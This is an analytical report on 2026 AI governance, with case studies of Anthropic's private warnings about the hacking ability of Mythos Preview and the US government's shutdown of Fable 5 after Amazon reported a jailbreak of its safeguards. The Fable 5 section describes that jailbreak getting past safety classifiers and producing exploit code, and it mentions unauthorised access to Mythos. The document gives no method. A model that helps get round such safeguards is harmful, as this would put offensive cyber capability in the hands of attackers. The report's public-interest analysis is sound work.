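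Some members of Congress want to close the American gap. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Congress could probably question a civilian agency more easily than the NSA. But CAISI is already part of a civilian department and stopped publishing its findings anyway, so the bill would also need to require publication.

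## Case study: Mythos Preview, from private warnings to an executive order

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic warned US officials about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. The warnings may well have led to the order, but this is harder to tell because a leak, press stories, government tests and a lobbying campaign all happened in the same ten weeks, and many of the key facts come from anonymous sources.

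| Date (2026) | Event | What the account rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A draft announcement of Mythos leaks | The documents; Anthropic confirmed the error |
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is warning top officials in private | Anonymous sources; Anthropic later confirmed that it gave briefings |
| About a week before 7 April | Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent question AI company heads by phone | Anonymous sources |
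| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Published documents |
| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs | Anonymous sources; a White House adviser later discussed it on television |
| 17 April | Amodei meets Bessent and the White House chief of staff | Anonymous sources |
| 23 April | OpenAI and Anthropic brief House Homeland Security staff | An unnamed committee aide; both companies confirmed |
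| 18 May | A congressman announces that Anthropic has loosened its confidentiality agreements | His press release |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of the order | Trump's own words; anonymous sources on who persuaded him |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | Official text |
| 22 June | The Five Eyes intelligence partners issue a warning | Public statement |

### The leak and the first warnings

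The public first learned of Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, and proposed giving defenders early access. So Anthropic was already planning to warn the public, and the leak released part of that warning 12 days early.

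Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported, without naming its sources, that Anthropic was privately telling top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Anthropic later confirmed the briefings on the record, but not the forecast. According to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, its spokesperson said that before any external release the company had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence.

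It is also unclear when the briefings began. Some customers were already testing Mythos by 26 March, so "before any external release" could mean before those customers got it or before the announcement in April. In a second article, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) cited Axios as reporting warnings at least a month before 10 April. The Axios story of 29 March gives no starting date. If Nolan's dating is right, officials knew about the model at least two weeks before the leak.

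### The vice president's call and the bank meeting

Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft and two security firms joined a call about a week before the April announcement. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, describe what appears to be the same call. In their account, Vance was alarmed that the new models could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns whose governments couldn't cope with such attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives.

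Vance's alarm was surprising, because in February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Ramkumar and colleagues' sources attribute his concern partly to a White House briefing before the call. The sources don't say who gave that briefing or whether it drew on Anthropic's evidence, which is the most important gap in the chronology.

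On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They invited the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Its sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the danger was to the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

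The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the two sides were in court. The dispute gave officials a reason to distrust Anthropic and gave the company a reason to show them how much they needed it. On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in what Axios called a potential thaw. If the warning helped to mend relations, it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but the company's later willingness to let others test the model made its motives less important.

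### Project Glasswing as a way of disclosing danger

Anthropic made its public warning on 7 April, alongside a restricted release of Mythos Preview. Under *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

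This is coordinated disclosure on an unusual scale. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic could not describe most of them without helping attackers, so outsiders couldn't check its main claim.

Anthropic's researchers admitted the problem and offered a partial solution. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of these, the researchers published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which means by 20 August for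 a flaw reported on 7 April.

A matching hash shows that Anthropic had written the document by April and hasn't changed it since, but not that the flaw was serious. To check severity, Carlini and colleagues relied on security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Anthropic paid the contractors, and 198 is a small share of several thousand, but software makers would also see the reports and could complain about bad ones.

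### What officials heard and what the public could read

| | Reportedly told to officials | Published on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Large-scale cyberattacks much more likely (anonymous sources) | Attacks of all kinds could become much more frequent and destructive |
| Time frame | 2026 (anonymous sources) | No date for an attack; similar abilities would spread before long |
| Technical detail | The model's full capabilities for attack and defence (Anthropic's spokesperson) | Test results and a few patched flaws |
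| Recommended action | Not known | Defenders should act now, and governments should help to assess and reduce the risk |

The private and public warnings describe the danger as about equally severe. They differ in technical detail, as we would expect under coordinated disclosure. Leaving the date out of the public warning is harder to excuse, because telling people that attacks were likely in 2026 would not have helped an attacker. The omission did little harm, since Axios had already published the forecast. Nolan also quotes the head of a security firm as saying that people at Anthropic expected such abilities to be broadly available in six to 18 months.

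Officials and Anthropic also described the restricted release differently. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic made wider release of such models depend on better safeguards and did not mention official approval. Hassett may have overstated the government's role, or Anthropic may have made a private promise that it left out of the announcement. A written record of the agreement would settle this, but neither side has published one.

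The April announcement did not call for any new law. It suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind, and it argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a position that serves the interests of an American AI company. Nobody has reported whether Anthropic asked officials for mandatory testing at the time, though Amodei publicly called for it in June.

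### Whether the warning was exaggerated

Some analysts dismissed the restricted release as marketing. The security firm AISLE lent this view some support by showing that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. But as Nolan explains, AISLE's researchers first picked out the code that contained the flaws. Mythos had the much harder task of searching whole programs, finding the weak points and proving that an attack on them worked.

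Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it a "step up" over earlier models, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared about fifteen sets of tests and judged the model a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. These checks support Anthropic's description of the model, but they can't establish how much more likely a large attack became, because that also depends on who gets such a model and how quickly defenders repair their software.

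Anthropic gave something up by withholding the model, though perhaps less than it appeared. The leaked draft described Mythos as expensive to run and not ready for general release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that White House officials worried the company lacked the computing power to serve government users if it admitted more companies, which Anthropic denied. Glasswing was also partly a sale, since participants would pay for the model once the free use ran out, at $125 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) it produced.

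### Who heard late, or heard only part

In early April, Anthropic staff met the operators of Australia's energy, water, telecommunications, health and transport services and urged them to prepare for AI-powered attacks. They left out the most important fact, that Mythos was about to arrive, as Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat* revealed. The Department of Home Affairs confirmed the meetings and said it was preparing its own briefings.

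The omission seems to have protected little. The model's name and its hacking ability had been in the press since 26 March, and operators could have benefited from a date without knowing about any particular flaw. An executive who hears only that AI attacks are getting worse may put the matter in next year's budget, but may call in extra staff on hearing that a much stronger model is weeks away. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid announcing a product in a private meeting, or may have promised US officials to say nothing, but the omission still made the briefing less useful.

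Other allies learned about the model in different ways. Britain's institute tested it. The European Commission confirmed on 17 April that it was in talks with Anthropic about models not yet available in Europe (Fortune, 2026). The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks three days after the announcement. None of these governments is known to have received the full briefing that Washington got before 7 April.

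Congressional staff received classified briefings on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic published its technical post. OpenAI told Axios that it briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said the session was part of its regular contact with congressional staff. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The companies want government help with this problem, so in the same meeting staff heard about both the danger posed by the companies' models and a threat to the companies themselves.

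Glasswing's confidentiality agreements posed the greatest risk to organisations outside the project. In a letter reproduced in *RELEASE* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Gottheimer objected that the agreements, as he understood them, stopped participants from telling anyone else about critical flaws they had found. On that reading, a large hospital that used Mythos to find a weakness could not warn a small hospital running similar software. Anthropic then announced exceptions that let participants share information about urgent threats with trusted partners. Gottheimer's office welcomed the change on 18 May, six weeks after the project began.

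Anthropic's original restriction, which kept hospitals from warning one another, reduced the risk of leaks while software makers prepared repairs. But a repair may take months, and the small hospital, if warned, could at least disconnect a vulnerable machine in the meantime. Secrecy also failed to keep outsiders from the model while the restriction was in force. Bloomberg reported in April that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

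### How the order was written, cancelled and signed

The White House first handled the problem informally, asking Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, which the company had hoped to extend from roughly 50 companies to 120. By early May, the White House was considering an executive order. Officials discussed several stronger versions. Anonymous sources told The Daily Signal that one would have required developers to give the government early access, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Hassett said on television that the process would be comparable to drug approval, and allies of the administration objected that this would slow the industry down.

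By 19 May officials had a draft order to share with companies. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published a text that let developers volunteer a model for up to 90 days before giving it to trusted partners, and that ruled out any mandatory licence. Some press accounts described the draft as much stricter, saying it demanded models at least 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, and an unnamed senior official told TechCentral.ie that all the companies had promised to comply.

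Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives beside him. He called off the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Musk called this false and wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign.

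Sacks's objections are the best known. He had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory, according to Politico reporting cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The draft banned licensing, but this could not fully address his concern, because a later president could replace the order. Semafor's sources said the opponents also found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office.

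There are also less dramatic explanations for the cancellation. Politico reported that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. Some in the industry also questioned why the Treasury would lead a project to find and fix software flaws, a job that usually belongs to the government's cybersecurity and standards agencies. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation".

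On 2 June Trump signed a revised order in private. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, found only two notable changes. The government would get access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners, rather than up to 90, and the Commerce Secretary was formally added to the officials to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

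Cooksey's verdict understates what the opponents got. The cut from 90 days to 30 removes two-thirds of the testers' maximum time, which matters most for flaws that take weeks to find. The administration had also dropped the compulsory versions before the May draft. Some people wanted stricter rules, including Senator Josh Hawley, who told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*) that reporting and monitoring should be mandatory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 87% said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security.

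Anthropic announced the same day that Glasswing would add about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company had worked closely with the US government before expanding. The White House had resisted a smaller expansion weeks earlier, so officials had evidently become more comfortable with the arrangement.

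### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the Five Eyes intelligence and security agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint public warning. They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) reports that they told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real attack. The agencies named no AI company, although they issued the warning ten days after Anthropic withdrew its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

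The agencies' time frame matches what Anthropic had reportedly told officials in March. Anthropic had briefed the American government and let the British test its model, so some of the agreement may come from shared evidence. The match would be strong support for Anthropic if the agencies had reached their time frame using intelligence that the company did not have. Australia's infrastructure operators had now received an urgent warning from their own government's agencies, about eleven weeks after the meetings at which Anthropic left out Mythos.

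### Did the private warnings move policy?

The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) reported that the White House stepped up its response within days of learning about the model. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, said officials were realising that AI progress had not levelled off as some had predicted. The order's contents also suggest a link to Mythos. It tells agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", nearly the same institutions Vance had worried about on the April call. It puts the Treasury, whose secretary, Bessent, had led much of the response to Mythos, in charge of coordinating repairs. Its trusted partners resemble the members of Glasswing.

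These similarities are good evidence that Mythos shaped the order, but much weaker evidence that the private warnings did. By the time of Vance's call, anyone could read about the model in Fortune or Axios, and the leak carried much the same message as the briefings. No published account says that the leak alarmed Vance, but officials would have been under more pressure to act once reporters were asking about it.

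Anthropic meant to publish anyway, so the private warnings could have brought the government's response forward only by the time between the first briefing and the announcement, probably a few weeks. The early notice may have mattered less than Anthropic's ability to answer officials' questions and give agencies the model, which a newspaper could not do. Platformer reported that the National Security Agency was soon using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

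Those official tests are the most plausible alternative explanation for the executive order. They probably came too late to explain Vance's call, but they would have given officials a reason to keep pursuing the issue after their initial alarm had faded. The tests also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, so it makes more sense to treat them as a second stage of the private warning than as a separate cause.

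The banks are less likely to have prompted the government's concern. By every account, Bessent and Powell called them in, and the government was already worried by then. Bank chiefs may have pressed for action afterwards, but no report shows that they did.

Other changes made an order easier to write. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos by early May, so the problem was no longer limited to one company. The Week's *AI* adds that other countries were drafting rules and that Sacks had left his White House post in March, though his successful call to Trump two months later suggests that his departure mattered less than it seemed. In February, OpenAI had publicly rated a model as highly capable at hacking without setting off a comparable panic. That suggests a public announcement was not enough by itself, although the February model was weaker.

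On this evidence, the private warnings probably sped up the first official response and let officials check the danger themselves. It is much less likely that the warnings would have led to the order without the publicity and the tests. Private persuasion had its clearest effect in May, when a few conversations with the president stopped the signing and a shorter review followed. The companies that supported the order had no chance to respond publicly to what its opponents told him.

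Dated records could separate these causes. If officials had asked staff to draft an order before 26 March, the private warnings must have persuaded them before the leak. The papers Vance saw before his call would show whether his information came from Anthropic's data, press reports or government tests. Comparing the dates of the order's first draft and the first NSA results would show whether testing started the process or only sustained it. Letters from the banks after 7 April would show any pressure from them. The best place to start is the Treasury's calendars and emails, which the Freedom of Information Act already covers. Records of the vice president and the president's closest advisers normally stay closed to public requests until five years after the administration ends.

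## Case study: the withdrawal of Fable 5 after another company's private report

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, his administration barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. A private warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had prompted the decision. Amazon and Anthropic gave officials opposite accounts of the same model, and the officials believed Amazon.

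Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners, as it had done with Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore give anyone some of the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

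### What officials knew before the release

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. The difference matters because an official who reads a notice and stays silent has not judged the model safe. Neither side has published the messages.

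Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and UK AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

Officials and Anthropic were already arguing over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was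 pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

Gizmodo noted that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. The Post's story suits Amazon because it traces the ban to something that happened before Amazon spoke to anyone. But the White House separately told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the telecommunications firm a couple of weeks earlier, so that part of the story doesn't depend on the Post.

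### Thursday and Friday

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, concluded that they had got round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this version to two people familiar with Amazon. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Jassy's report less accidental.

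Amazon shared its written report with officials on Thursday night, according to Axios. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Nobody has named these companies or revealed what they said. They may have found problems of their own or repeated what they had heard from Amazon.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which officials cited a "national security threat", gave no details and demanded that both models come down within 90 minutes. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the controls. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

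Under the controls, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

The June order contained no mechanism for stopping a release, so officials looked for another law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks they probably used rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose such a restriction by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein found this use of the rules plausible on its face, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026), Helen Toner, a former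 OpenAI board member, objected that export controls also kept allies from using the models for cyber defence.

The two sides disagree about much of what happened.

| Question | Administration officials and advisers | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the release responsible? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead | The government knew the plan and approved it |
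| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Hours of talks from early on Friday | A 90-minute deadline, with no earlier mention of a security threat |
| Did Amodei refuse to act? | He refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It could let people operate a cyberweapon | It was narrow and revealed nothing that other models couldn't |

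Both accounts of the refusal could be true. Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later, so it probably had no adequate fix ready on Friday afternoon. If withdrawal was the only way to comply in time, Amodei could have refused to withdraw Fable but been willing to repair it.

### How access came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. These included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

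Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what changed in the meantime. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside federal testers, computing power for the testers' research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It is unclear which of these promises officials demanded and which Anthropic volunteered.

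The settlement doesn't show who was right about the danger. The government could accept the new classifier as the repair it had wanted, and Anthropic could install it and still maintain that the original flaw was trivial.

A better clue comes from Anthropic, which said that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick's own experts apparently thought well of the safeguards he had judged inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and no published account covers whether Lutnick consulted CAISI before signing the letter.

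### Was the response out of proportion?

Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing dangerous. It had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only harmless material, and Anthropic believes this is what happened.

To test this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models it tried could do that too, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a jailbreak this narrow justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

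Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the demonstration code. Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the code was central to them. Later tests suggest that the code was harmless, but the omission would not have reassured an official who had Amazon's report.

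Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. In the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to remove this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris adds that the controls would not affect foreign models, and expected many of these to match Fable within months. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support the prediction about software repair.

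Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so this is an expert's opinion, though Anthropic chose the expert. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not yet read the report, which makes the number of signatures weaker evidence.

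Officials could reasonably reply that a small hole in Fable's safeguards might matter more than a similar hole in GPT-5.5's, even if both produced the same result in one test. Fable had Mythos's full hacking ability behind its safeguards, and the weaker models did not. Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing out of Fable that weaker models could not also produce. It does not rule out that someone more persistent would have got further, although thousands of hours of earlier testing make that less likely.

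### Why officials believed Amazon

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). With that much at stake, Amazon would normally want to reassure officials about Fable, so by Calvert's argument about biased advisers, its warning deserved extra weight.

That argument is weaker if Jassy did not expect the warning to do Amazon much harm. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he foresaw export controls. If he expected Anthropic to patch the flaw in a few days, he risked very little by mentioning it. Amazon also develops its own AI models and has cloud customers to protect from attacks, and either could make it more likely to raise an alarm. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but officials acted against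 only one company.

Amazon also had a report to show. Anthropic replied that other models could do the same. That claim was just as easy to test, but officials would have needed time to test it, and they gave themselves less than a day. Anthropic did not publish its full comparison until the end of the month, so it isn't surprising that officials relied on Amazon's report over Anthropic's assurance.

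Anthropic's manner also seems to have counted against it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". Another complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". These people were justifying a heavily criticised decision, so they had reason to make Anthropic sound careless. But Anthropic was dismissing a flaw in a product it had launched three days earlier, less than two weeks after filing for a share sale. A company in that position would probably call the flaw minor even if it were serious.

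### The Pentagon dispute

Trust between the two sides was already poor because of the Pentagon dispute. In February Amodei had refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). In March Judge Rita Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that a company could be given the label for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

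Some critics saw the export controls as another punishment. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, pointed out that the government left other models with similar hacking abilities under a voluntary system. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. But David Sacks and a White House official denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute.

A likely connection is that the dispute left Anthropic with few allies in government. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance and now regretted it: "They screwed us." Officials who had already defended Anthropic once may not have wanted to do so again after learning about 50 unapproved Mythos users and a jailbreak. Pure revenge is a less likely explanation, because the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April and lifted the controls within three weeks.

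### Did Anthropic's own warnings bring on the ban?

*How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that some technologists blamed the ban on Anthropic's repeated talk of danger, especially about Mythos. A few hours after the shutdown, Albergotti wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had been the leading lobbyist for taking AI's dangers seriously, and that "The government was listening." He thought Anthropic might have been wrong about Mythos and, if so, would share the blame for the government's overreaction.

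Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a long-standing sceptic of such warnings, attacked the ban itself. In TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he compares it to banning the printing press and says of those behind it, "They want to keep control". The motive he alleges would apply even if Anthropic had kept quiet. LeCun has founded an open-source AI company, which could benefit if customers lose faith in closed American models.

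The chronology partly supports the critics. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that the release of Mythos changed the administration's hands-off approach to AI. After the ban, an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Officials might have dismissed Amazon's report if they had thought of Fable as an ordinary chatbot.

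Officials had already heard Anthropic's strongest warnings in the spring. They responded with a voluntary review and then let Fable go on sale. The important new event between 9 and 12 June was Amazon's report. The earlier push for export controls came from the dispute over the list of Mythos users, which was unrelated to Amodei's essays.

Officials' stated reasons support the same conclusion. Sacks said the aim was to make Anthropic fix the jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. An anonymous source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) gave a third reason, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never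 raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

All three reasons depend on Mythos being dangerous, and officials first heard that it was from Anthropic. By June, however, American agencies had used Mythos Preview and British testers had published their own results. The government would probably have worried about a model this capable even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Sacks cited Anthropic's warnings about AI as a reason to distrust its reassurance that Fable was safe. NewKerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how the company could promote Mythos as a cyberweapon and then call a jailbreak not serious. Officials trusted the reassurance less because it came from a company known for its warnings, whereas Calvert's argument would have them trust it more. They may have done so because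 Anthropic was now defending its own product rather than warning about AI in general.

The warnings therefore look like part of the background to the ban, while Amazon's report was the trigger. We can't be sure, because we don't know what would have happened that week if Anthropic had said less about risk. Amazon's report is also still secret, and nearly everything known about the private calls comes from people with a reputation to protect. OpenAI is the nearest comparison. The Financial Times found that it talked about risk and regulation about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet it had to restrict a model within two weeks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Anthropic's warnings had helped shape the policy that OpenAI faced.

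### What other developers learned

On 24 June Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, quotes him saying officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. The earliest partner-clearance message in the government's index of withheld records is dated 25 June, though it might be about Mythos 5, which officials cleared for American users that week.

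The government treated OpenAI much more gently than Anthropic. It raised its concerns before OpenAI's launch, so OpenAI didn't have to withdraw a product that customers were already using. In both cases, officials decided who could have a new model, even though the executive order they acted under had ruled out compulsory licensing. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer risk defying the White House.

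Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the organiser of the open letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Fear of another recall might lead developers to remove abilities that defenders rely on. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might also become less open with the government about their models.

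Officials learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, so staying quiet would not have protected Anthropic. Once a developer's partners and customers can test a model, the developer no longer controls what the government hears, and its best chance of a fair hearing is to report the problem first. Amazon told Anthropic before it told officials, so Anthropic may have had the chance to report first, but there is no published account of it taking the finding to the government before Jassy did.

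The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have made the argument between Bessent and Amodei that Friday more precise. But the companies drafting it also sell the models, so they would benefit from a scale that rates few jailbreaks as severe.

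## Case study: incidents and the encryption findings, and who was told first

In the second half of 2026, AI companies had to report harm that their own models had done, and then flaws in encryption that almost every computer relies on. Computer security has an established procedure for deciding who hears about a flaw first, called coordinated disclosure, but it was developed for ordinary software bugs.

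### How coordinated disclosure works

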